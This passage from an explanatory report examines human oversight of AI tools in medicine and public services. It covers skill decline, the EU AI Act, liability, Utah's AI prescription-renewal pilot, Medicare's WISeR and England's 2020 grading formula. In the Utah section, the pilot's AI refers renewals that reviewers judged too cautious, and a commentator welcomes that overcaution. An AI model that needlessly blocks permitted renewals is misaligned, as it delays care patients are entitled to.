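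It is hard to tell a real decline from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 procedures from each period. The Polish doctors averaged only 42 each in the first period, so their ordinary work could not have shown whether a particular doctor had declined. A test made up of stored cases is more useful because every case can have something to find. If a doctor's score fell from 90% to 80% between two sets of 200 equally difficult cases, the fall would be unlikely to be due to chance.

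On the same test, the doctor could rate how sure she is of each answer. If she is less confident than before but just as accurate, the hospital can show her the results. If she is less accurate, she needs practice.

### Learning how the tool fails

Professionals might also keep their judgement by studying the tool's mistakes. General training in AI doesn't seem to be enough. The doctors in Qazi's trial had such training, and false advice still lowered their scores. The Rising Researcher Academy newsletter *Half using AI is worse than not using it at all* cites a finding that more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong AI answers in written cases.

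Practising on cases with the tool may work better. In a field experiment with 336 medical students, He, Li and colleagues (2025) found that training with AI improved lung cancer diagnosis, as did having AI help during the task. Students who had both were the most accurate. But the experiment measured how well they diagnosed, and students can become more accurate with a good tool without getting better at noticing when it is wrong. A course on one tool's known failures, such as the kinds of growth it tends to miss, would address this more directly, but these results don't show whether it works.

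### Skills that may safely lapse

All these remedies take time, and some skills may not be worth that time. At the meeting Tanner reported on, Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, said he once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen and fix the problem if something went wrong. Over the next 15 to 20 years, the technology improved until surgeons could handle many of those complications without open surgery. Lenharo reports that Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, hopes people will consider which skills they want to maintain and which they are willing to outsource.

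Chehade's story is encouraging, but it leaves out the patients who meanwhile needed open surgery from a surgeon who had rarely done it. Keyhole surgery also replaced one human skill with another, so the surgeon still operates and can see whether the bleeding has stopped. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic tool, however, may lose the skill needed to tell whether the tool is right.

Letting a skill go is reasonable when the tool is reliable, is available when needed, and produces work that people can check without that skill. A teacher can forget how to add up marks quickly, because anyone can catch a mistake with a calculator. A mathematician can stop checking every line of a long proof if Lean checks it, provided she can still read the formal statement. But a reviser who loses her Somali has no other way to check a Somali translation, and a teacher who can no longer judge an essay can check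 a grade only against other people's opinions. Spotting growths during a colonoscopy falls between these cases, since a missed growth may be found at the next examination or only years later as cancer.

How available the tool must be depends on how long the work can wait. If the software is down, a hospital can postpone a routine colonoscopy until the next day, but not stroke treatment. For such emergencies, it could keep only a few doctors in practice at working without the software, as long as it also trained their successors.

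If AI alone comes to outperform doctors who use it, as Emanuel and his co-authors predict, hospitals will have less reason to keep every doctor able to review every diagnosis. They will still need some people who can diagnose unaided, because specialists often supply the correct answers used to test the tools. Without them, a hospital could struggle to tell whether its tool had become less accurate, and training replacements would take years.

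## Who answers for a wrong decision

Even in a hospital where doctors can still diagnose without the AI tool, the doctor and the tool will sometimes both be wrong. Complaints reach the doctor first because her name is on the report, although other people chose the tool, set its limits and decided how many scans she had to read.

### One missed bleed and five parties

In a hypothetical case, a hospital in an EU country uses software to look for bleeding in head scans. The software marks an 84-year-old man's scan as clear, and the radiologist agrees. The man goes home with a small bleed that later leaves him disabled.

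| Party | What it knew | What it could have changed | Its main legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The tool missed 4% of bleeds in tests, but 15% of small bleeds in patients over 80 | The tool, or the warning, which was on page 60 of the manual | Make a safe product that people can oversee |
| Hospital (the deployer) | Many of its patients were over 80, and it had raised each radiologist's list from 60 scans a shift to 90 | The purchase, local testing and the workload | Assign competent overseers, support them and monitor the tool |
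| Radiologist | The scan and the word "clear" | Her reading of this scan | Meet the professional standard of care |
| Insurer | Three claims about the same tool at other hospitals | The price and conditions of cover | Pay valid claims under its contract |
| Regulator | Two reports of similar misses | Warnings, restrictions or a recall | Enforce the safety rules |

The radiologist had 90 scans to read in an eight-hour shift, which left just over five minutes for each, down from eight. The developer knew that the tool was weak on very old patients, and the hospital knew that it treated many of them, but neither told her. Only she could have caught this bleed, but the developer and the hospital could have prevented many similar misses. Gitau points out that the EU's AI Act requires monitoring and traceability but doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among the clinician, the developer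 and the institution.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who are blamed when an automated system fails, though they had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, blaming the nearest operator protects the system and those who designed and ran it.

One of Madeleine Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the trouble and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Within two weeks, the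 *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on "human error" in a headline.

The operators' actions did make the accident worse, and Elish doesn't deny it. But an operator can be at fault and still get more than a fair share of the blame. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Investigators found that the driver had been watching a video on her phone, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's self-driving system was in control. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

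In the imaginary hospital, a fair inquiry would ask what a competent radiologist could have done with the same information and the same five minutes. Disciplining this radiologist won't protect the next patient if most would have missed the bleed. If most would have caught it, she bears some responsibility, but so does the hospital if the longer list made such lapses more likely.

### Oversight rules that protect bad tools

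Elish writes about blame after an accident. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that a human check can do damage before anything goes wrong, by making a flawed tool seem safe enough to buy. He examined 41 policy documents that call for human oversight. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the protection these policies assume, and that the policies shift responsibility from agency leaders and suppliers to the staff who operate the tools.

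The Detroit police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The system's suppliers and the police chief blamed the officers, and the chief said, "What failed was a horrible investigation". The force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and his department kept using it.

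Green's other main example is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Eric Loomis had challenged his sentence because the judge had seen a score from COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court allowed such scores as long as judges kept their discretion and received a written list of concerns about the tool. It upheld the sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

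Green concludes that if officials don't trust a tool without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. That is too strong as a general rule. A tool may be weak only on cases that people handle well, as in the breast-screening study of learned deferral. Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff could override many of its errors. Much of his evidence comes from simple risk scores, used by judges or by volunteers in experiments. But he is right to put the burden of proof on institutions. An institution that defends a tool by pointing to its human check should have to show how many errors the check catches.

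### Whether a named person still helps

People may work more carefully when they know they will have to answer for the result. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flight task and an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who had to account for their accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias than those who didn't have to account for anything. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) also lists a user's accountability among the factors that researchers have linked to the bias.

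The World Economic Forum article describes Diana, a senior bank manager in Kuala Lumpur whom regulators hold responsible for a lending model's mistakes. She questions the model, flags suspect results and takes responsibility for the corrections. This is an anecdote, with no comparison to a bank that has nobody in her position. Diana also has the seniority to get changes made, which a radiologist with 90 scans to read may lack. Accountability is more likely to improve decisions if each person answers for what she controls. The radiologist would answer for her reading, and a named executive for the number of scans she is assigned and the decision to buy the tool.

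A human check also makes people more willing to accept AI, which gives institutions a reason to add one even if it catches no errors. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article by psychologists and other researchers, reports strong evidence for this effect but only limited evidence that human involvement reduces errors. Patients may assume that a doctor can explain the tool's answer, change it if they object, and take responsibility if it is wrong. If she can do none of these things, her presence leads them to trust the system based on false assumptions.

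A hospital that uses AI can gain some acceptance by adding a doctor, though not necessarily as much as the doctor would earn alone. Reis and colleagues (2024) gave people identical medical advice but varied its supposed source. Participants rated the advice as less reliable when they believed it came from a doctor working with AI than when they believed it came from a doctor alone.

### What the EU AI Act requires

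The AI Act splits responsibility for oversight of high-risk systems between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's page *Article 14* lists what overseers must be able to do, including understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 14 also calls for a stop button or something similar.

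Article 26 requires the deployer to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to Laux and Ruschemeier. The European Commission's page *Article 26* adds that the deployer must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If using the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use, according to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing. In the imaginary hospital, a regulator could argue that five minutes per scan was not the "necessary support".

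Regulators cannot yet make that argument under the Act, because the EU has postponed these duties. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives their start date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include marking students' work, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also amend the Act's list of product laws, so the rules for diagnostic tools may change again.

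Many older tools may never come under these rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the postponement, exempts systems already on the market by the relevant date unless their design changes significantly. Developers can keep selling new copies of an exempt model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the bleed-detection tool went on sale for private hospitals in 2027, it would stay exempt if left unchanged, but a redesign to fix its weakness with older patients might bring it under the Act. The regulation also softened the duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

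### How the Act treats automation bias

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier believe that no earlier EU law named one. They argue that Article 14 is wrong to make only the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, because the provider controls only some of its causes, such as the screen design and the instructions. Workload, training and the working environment are under the deployer's control. They would therefore read Article 26 as giving deployers a similar duty.

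A provider might try to comply by adding an on-screen warning not to rely too much on the tool. Laux and Ruschemeier think the law should require measures that work, since Article 14 calls for "effective" oversight. Proving a breach would still be hard, because one wrong decision can't show that a radiologist was biased. Experts would have to look for patterns, such as time stamps showing that she approved hundreds of scans within seconds.

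Another gap is that a provider can keep a tool out of the high-risk category by deciding for itself that a use listed in Annex III poses no significant risk, for example because the tool only prepares material for a human assessment. The Act's introductory text gives the translation of initial documents as an example of such preparation. A machine translation in an asylum file might therefore fall outside Articles 14 and 26, even though one wrong date could decide whether the judge believes the applicant.

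An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies to some of these decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that seriously affect someone, and adding a human signature may not be enough to avoid it. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. In the terms used earlier, the court considered effective as well as formal authority. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision could still count as automated even if everyone had complied with the AI Act's oversight rules.

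Some laws elsewhere focus on formal authority. Canada's directive on automated decisions, as Green quotes it, says that for federal decisions with a high or very high impact, "the final decision must be made by a human". That sentence alone would allow a human to approve the machine's decisions without reviewing them. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, bans people from obstructing or disabling human oversight. The World Economic Forum article suggests that an institution could break this law by letting its staff's judgement decline, but a ban on obstruction more naturally covers deliberate acts. Malaysia's proposed right to human review addresses the problem more directly, because the reviewer would need both the authority and the competence to overrule the machine.

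### Compensation for the patient

Breaking the AI Act can lead to a fine, but the fine doesn't go to the patient. He could sue the doctor or hospital for negligence under national law, or the developer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. Member states have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. The patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused his injury, but not that the developer was careless.

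Even a defect could be very hard to prove in an AI system. If the patient's claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. It can also presume that the system was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the claim is likely to be right.

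The directive also limits how far a developer can shift the blame onto the doctor. If a defect and another person's mistake together caused the injury, the developer still owes the patient full compensation. It can't reduce the patient's claim by arguing that the radiologist should have noticed the bleed, though national law may let it recover some of the money from the hospital afterwards.

One miss wouldn't prove a defect, because no test catches everything. A tool that misses 4% of bleeds may be as safe as people are entitled to expect. The man would have a better case if he argued that a tool that misses 15% of bleeds in patients like him needed a prominent warning.

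The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as some damage to property and data. A patient who took the wrong dose because of a defective translation tool could therefore have a claim, but a student who lost a university place because of a wrong grade would usually have to rely on other law. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue for negligence involving AI.

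### Blame for following the tool or ignoring it

A doctor takes a legal risk whether she accepts a tool's advice or rejects it. The patient's lawyer can ask why she ignored a correct warning or why she accepted a wrong answer without thinking for herself.

In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how jurors might react by asking 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The cases differed in whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the abnormality. According to AZmed, a company that sells radiology software, 50.0% of participants held the radiologist liable when the AI had also missed the brain bleed, and 72.9% did when the AI had found it. AZmed gives the figures for the lung cancer as 63.5% and 78.7%.

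A radiologist who misses something that AI correctly finds could be worse off than one who misses it without using AI, Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). This makes some sense, since a correct alert gives the radiologist a reason to look again. But jurors who hear about the one alert she wrongly dismissed may never hear about the false ones she was right to dismiss. When the researchers told participants that half of the AI's alerts were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for a missed brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%.

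A radiologist who knows these results has a reason to accept every alert. If half the alerts are false, half the patients she sends for further tests won't need them. Her fear of a lawsuit would then give the tool more authority than its accuracy justifies. Agreeing with the tool doesn't fully protect her, since half of the participants still blamed the radiologist when the AI had also missed the bleed. The experiment didn't cover harm from false alerts, such as an unnecessary operation.

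A follow-up study in 2026 suggests that the order of work also affects blame. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, nearly 300 mock jurors considered another missed brain bleed. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care if the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% if the radiologist had read it twice. AJMC (2026) notes that the study can't predict real verdicts and that nobody knows whether a second reading would reduce blame if the AI had also missed the bleed.

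A second reading may protect the doctor more than the patient. In the heart-sound experiment described earlier, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice were no more accurate overall. A hospital could spend money on a procedure that impresses jurors without reducing errors. Brian Sheppard, a law professor and one of the researchers, says such results can help people decide whether to buy a tool, which workflow to require and whether to settle a case. An insurer could use them too, but should also ask for evidence that the workflow catches mistakes.

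### What an accountable institution does

Researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital system tested a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, locally on the records of more than 38,000 hospital stays. Wong and colleagues reported in 2021 that the tool's AUC, a measure of how well it separates patients with sepsis from those without, was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 the developer had reported. The tool missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

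In April 2020, the hospital deactivated the tool because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the tool had begun to produce spurious alerts. To act this quickly, an institution needs someone who watches the tool and has the power to stop it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends naming the reviewer and recording what she may decide, what should make her intervene, and whom she should contact.

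Some warning signs appear before anyone knows which answers were wrong. Suppose a tool normally flags 5% of head scans for possible bleeding. In a month with 2,000 scans, the hospital would expect about 100 flags, and chance would rarely move the total by more than 20. If the tool flags only 60, something has probably changed. The cause might be a software update, a new scanner or a different mix of patients. The tool's owner should find out which quickly, because the tool may be missing bleeds.

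The record of first views described earlier can also help explain individual errors, if it logs the tool's answer and the final decision separately, each with a time. In the imaginary case, the log might show that the radiologist suspected a bleed and changed her mind after the tool answered "clear". The hospital should then look at how the tool influences its staff. If she had noticed nothing wrong before the tool answered, the hospital should look at how difficult the scan was and how much time she had.

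Such a log could also be used against her in court, because it might show that she abandoned the right answer. Doctors who fear this may record vague first impressions, which would make the log useless for learning. The hospital can reduce the problem by explaining how it will use the records and by not punishing people for an honest change of mind, though it can't promise that a court will never see the records. It should keep them for much longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum, because under the Product Liability Directive an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible.

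Staff and the people affected also need an easy way to report mistakes. In Massachusetts, a teacher noticed the essay-scoring fault that the state's checks had missed. The institution should pass serious cases to the developer and the regulator, who can recognise a pattern in 40 missed diagnoses across a country when two at one hospital may look like bad luck.

Switching a tool off is practical only if people can do the work without it. If the imaginary hospital raised its radiologists' lists to 90 scans because the tool saved time, it would need extra staff, shorter lists or another hospital's help on the day it stopped using the tool. The hospital should arrange this before buying the tool, or the person with the power to switch it off may not dare to.

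## Public control over where tools are used

A patient who distrusts an AI tool can complain or sue, but she usually has no say in whether her hospital or state adopts it. When a public body makes that choice, democratic oversight has six parts:

1. A law passed beforehand allows the deployment and limits it.
2. The public hears about it before it starts.
3. The people it affects, including professionals whose work it changes, can comment while the plan can still change.
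4. Somebody with no stake in the result evaluates it.
5. A person who gets a wrong decision can appeal to someone able to reverse it.
6. Someone outside the project can stop it.

Each of these tests gives someone a chance to find a mistake that the project's staff missed. The tests don't guarantee a good choice, since a legislature can approve a bad tool even after a long consultation.

### Utah's prescription pilot

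In 2024, Utah's legislature passed SB 149, which created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily waive state rules so companies can test AI. Under this law, the startup Doctronic renews prescriptions through a chatbot. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure; despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in her health. The software checks a national pharmacy database, then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes her to a doctor. It can't start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. The service costs $4 and covers about 190 drugs, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?*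 (2026).

The state agreed not to treat the software as practising without a licence, and not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals for patients she has no contact with. The agreement therefore allows a doctor to sign renewals without exercising any judgement. It also exempts the software from the usual telehealth duty to keep medical records and give patients access to them.

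Doctors were to withdraw in stages. They would review the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy received them and the next 1,000 patients' afterwards. After that, the system would act alone, and doctors would check a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. In the agreement, the 250 is a total across all medicines, but Nolan (2026) reported that, according to the company, it applied to each category of medicine. In April, Deseret News (2026) reported that the system had to refill 250 prescriptions in each of nine drug classes before leaving the first stage. That makes at least 2,250 renewals, a much stricter condition than the agreement's.

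Journalists later obtained the company's reports to the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of their findings, there were 2,317 requests from January to September 2026, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. If the stricter rule counts completed renewals, the system can't have finished the first stage in every class by then. The low total also limits what anyone can conclude about benefits, since about three quarters of requests did not end in a renewal by the AI.

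### What 97% agreement means

Doctronic says its system agrees with human doctors 97% of the time. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains the figure, which comes from the company's own doctors. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two agreed with the AI.

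Because the company sought a second opinion only after a disagreement, that opinion could raise the score but never lower it. If doctors objected to 9% of renewals at random, two of them would object to the same renewal only 0.8% of the time (0.09 × 0.09), and the score would be 99%. In the pilot, both objected about 3% of the time. They had probably noticed some of the same real problems, unless the second doctor was just following the first.

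Nonalgorithmic reports that both doctors disagreed with the AI over safety in 13 of the reviewed renewals. If doctors reviewed about 600 renewals, that is roughly 2%. At that rate, a system renewing 10,000 prescriptions a month would issue about 200 that two doctors would have questioned. A 5% to 10% sample would include 10 to 20 of these, which doctors would see only after the prescriptions had gone out.

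About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its system and its doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. This is reassuring about the supervised service, but it is weak evidence about the software alone, because doctors were authorising every renewal. The sample is also small. Even if one renewal in 200 caused serious harm, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no serious harm in 600 renewals.

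The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor, and reviewers considered 31% of those referrals too cautious. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) calls the results very reasonable and welcomes overcaution in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would spare some patients needless delays, but it could also let through some renewals that a doctor should have stopped. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, argued that agreement rates alone don't establish safety. Before any renewals go out without a doctor's prior approval, it wants independent evidence on whether the system misses important problems.

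The pilot may miss problems because it lacks data. As researchers wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, in a passage quoted by Nonalgorithmic, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that a pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient collected but not her laboratory results or her doctor's notes. It also accepts that these matter most for chronic illness, which the pilot treats. The office is reassured that the pilot's drug list excludes medicines needing routine laboratory monitoring, but the memo also says kidney tests are relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list.

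The office considered requiring access to each patient's records or a free video visit, but recommended that Doctronic offer these and let patients decline. It cited an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary-care provider, so a strict requirement might exclude people who need the service most. That is a fair reason not to require existing records, but a weaker one for letting patients skip a free video visit.

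### The medical board's objections

Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, says he and his colleagues learned of the state's AI prescribing pilot from the news in January, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that the pilot had started in December.

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board argued in its letter that every refill requires a doctor to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and that the board's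 role was advisory. They also objected that the board had written the letter outside a public meeting. Doctronic said it was taking part "as designed", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

The board lost the argument over suspension but seems to have influenced the pilot. In its May memo, the state proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, after board members and others raised concerns. It also proposed that patients on blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and that requests with any warning sign go to a doctor. In *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the board, the State of Utah lists one drug as removed and asks members to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. Clinicians could have raised the same concerns before the first patient used the service.

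The memo also criticised Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. A patient who renewed one drug every month would pay $24 in six months, so her cap would be $200, even if a wrong renewal put her in hospital. The agreement with the state preserved patients' legal remedies, but the terms could have made those remedies nearly worthless. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and its presentation lists updated terms among the improvements. Nonalgorithmic notes that the company carries malpractice insurance, but also that the *JAMA Internal Medicine* article, published in August, still describes terms that cap damages and require individual arbitration.

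Utah had legal authority in advance, but it notified the public late and heard some of the most important objections even later. A patient can ask for a human review or complain to the state, but she is unlikely to do either when the software wrongly grants the renewal she asked for.

Independent evaluation was also an afterthought. Early on, Michelle Mello, the Stanford legal scholar, found no plans for it, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. The state has since recruited ten volunteer clinicians to review the company's data. In October it announced outside evaluators alongside new pilots, including acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce,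 2026) lists four companies, Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and says that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. Legion's pilot covers psychiatric drugs. Utah was expanding the programme while the review of its first pilot was still under way. Mello had warned about this kind of "scope creep", according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*.

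The state's AI office can cancel the agreement at any time and for any reason. But the office also negotiated the deal, and its parent department announced it as a "groundbreaking partnership" in a news release (Utah Department of Commerce), so its officials may be slow to admit failure. The legislature could stop the pilot by changing the law, though not quickly. The FDA might also have authority over the software, but Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought its permission.

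### Medicare's WISeR model

The main danger in Utah is that software approves a drug it should have stopped, whereas in WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) it is that a patient doesn't get a treatment she needs. WISeR is a trial in Medicare, the American health programme mainly for older people. The trial began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments that a doctor has already chosen, such as skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. A doctor can ask for approval first, or treat the patient and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays.

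The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, said in its June 2025 announcement that "licensed clinicians, not machines" would make the final decision that a request fails Medicare's coverage rules. A spokesman told KFF Health News that a qualified clinician would review every request before it could be denied. This protects patients at the right point, because the software can't deny a request by itself. But the clinician works for the screening company or on its behalf, usually hasn't met the patient, and judges whether the paperwork meets the rules.

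A licensed reviewer can also approve denials without much thought. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a private insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the system sped up payment for routine services and didn't block care. WISeR's promise of clinical review would mean more if CMS published how long reviewers spent on each denial and how often they rejected the software's recommendation.

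This is more pressing because the companies are paid a share of the spending they prevent. CMS says that it adjusts payment for quality and bans pay tied to denial rates, but that ban doesn't remove the incentive to refuse expensive care. If a company's share were 10%, refusing a $20,000 implant would earn it $2,000, while a careful 20-minute review might cost $50.

WISeR has a firm legal basis. The Affordable Care Act lets CMS waive some Medicare rules to test new ways of paying for care, and requires it to evaluate each test and publish the results. CMS announced WISeR six months before it began, so the public had more notice than in Utah. But CMS had already settled the main design when it made the announcement, and patients in the six states couldn't opt out while staying in traditional Medicare.

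If the company refuses approval in advance, the doctor can send more evidence and ask again as often as she likes, but she can't use Medicare's formal appeals process until she has provided the treatment and Medicare has denied the claim. A patient who can't risk having to pay for the treatment may therefore never reach an appeal.

People rarely appeal denials by private Medicare plans. According to KFF, a health policy research group, these plans denied 3.2 million requests for prior approval in 2023. Patients or doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and the plans fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the ones appealed. People probably appealed the strongest cases, so the share of all denials that were wrong may be lower. But if only a tenth of the denials that nobody appealed were wrong, that would be more than 280,000 mistakes, nearly as many as the appeals corrected.

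Congress can stop WISeR. A House committee voted in September 2025 to block its funding, but the trial went ahead.

### England's exam algorithm

In 2020, the British government cancelled school exams in England because of Covid-19. Ofqual, the exams regulator, used a statistical formula, much simpler than today's AI, to set A-level grades, which largely determine university places. Teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. For larger classes, the formula did not use the teachers' grades. It adjusted the school's recent results in that subject for the students' earlier attainment, then assigned the resulting grades in rank order.

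Suppose a school had 20 chemistry students, and in past years one in 20 had usually earned an A. If the teacher thought three deserved an A this time, but the class's earlier results were no better than usual, only the top-ranked student would get one, however good the other two students' work was. Small classes kept their teachers' grades, which were usually more generous. This favoured private schools, where small classes are more common.

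On 13 August, students learned that the formula had lowered about 39% of the grades their teachers had given them. They protested in the streets. Scotland had already abandoned a similar system, and on 17 August England gave each student the higher of the teacher's grade and the formula's.

The formula failed despite having legal authority and a consultation behind it. The education secretary had formally directed Ofqual to keep the spread of grades close to previous years, and Ofqual had received more than 12,000 responses to a consultation in April. But it didn't publish the full method until results day, although a committee of MPs had asked for it in July. In the spring, the Royal Statistical Society had offered two experts to help, but it withdrew the offer because Ofqual wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement that the society thought would stop them from commenting on the model.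 Students who simply deserved a better grade also had no workable way to appeal. On 15 August, Ofqual issued rules for appeals based on practice exams, then withdrew them within hours.

Public pressure corrected the grades in four days because the harm was easy to see. Hundreds of thousands of students received their results on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers had predicted. A patient whose prescription should have changed has nothing similar to compare it with, and she may not know anyone else who uses the service.

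Even this quick correction came too late for some students. The university admissions service estimated that about 15,000 students who had lost their first-choice place now had the grades for it, but many courses were already full. The share of A-level grades at A or A* rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%, because teachers had graded optimistically. An open test of the method in June could have revealed its unfairness in time to design something better than either set of grades.

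### Registers, impact assessments and citizens' panels

Governments have tried several ways of involving the public earlier. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their algorithms in 2020. The British government made its own register compulsory for central departments in early 2024, but The Guardian reported in November 2024 that no department had added an entry since. A register helps journalists and campaigners find tools to investigate, but there is little evidence that an entry has itself led anyone to change or withdraw a tool.

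In an impact assessment, an agency considers possible harms before it starts a project. Canada requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire before they automate decisions, and the score determines which safeguards apply, such as outside review and human involvement. This process is weakened by having each department answer the questions about its own project.

Amsterdam provides better evidence that testing can stop a deployment. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported in 2025 that the city had built a model to select welfare applications for investigation. An early version wrongly flagged applicants who weren't Dutch more often than those who were, so the developers adjusted it. A council representing welfare recipients opposed the whole idea from the start, but the city went ahead with a live pilot. In the pilot, the model was biased in a different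 way, wrongly flagging Dutch citizens and women more often. The city dropped the model only after seeing these results.

Citizens' panels can reveal what people value. In 2019, two 18-member citizens' juries, in Coventry and Manchester, spent several days hearing from experts about AI decisions. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, most jurors preferred a more accurate system to one whose decisions could be explained. For recruitment and criminal justice, they put more weight on explanations. The juries informed official guidance on explaining AI decisions, but they weren't considering a particular deployment and had no power to stop one.

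A panel would have more influence if an agency had to consult it before signing a contract and publish a reply to each recommendation. An impact assessment would have more influence if the agency stated in advance which results would end the project. Utah, for example, could have said it would pause renewals for any drug class in which two doctors objected to more than 1% of them.

### Delay, expertise and self-interest

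Supporters of fast deployment argue that delay leads to deaths. Utah's memo cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year in connection with not taking their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting prescriptions, including cost. That would be 37,500 deaths a year, or roughly 30 a month in Utah, which has about 1% of the country's people.

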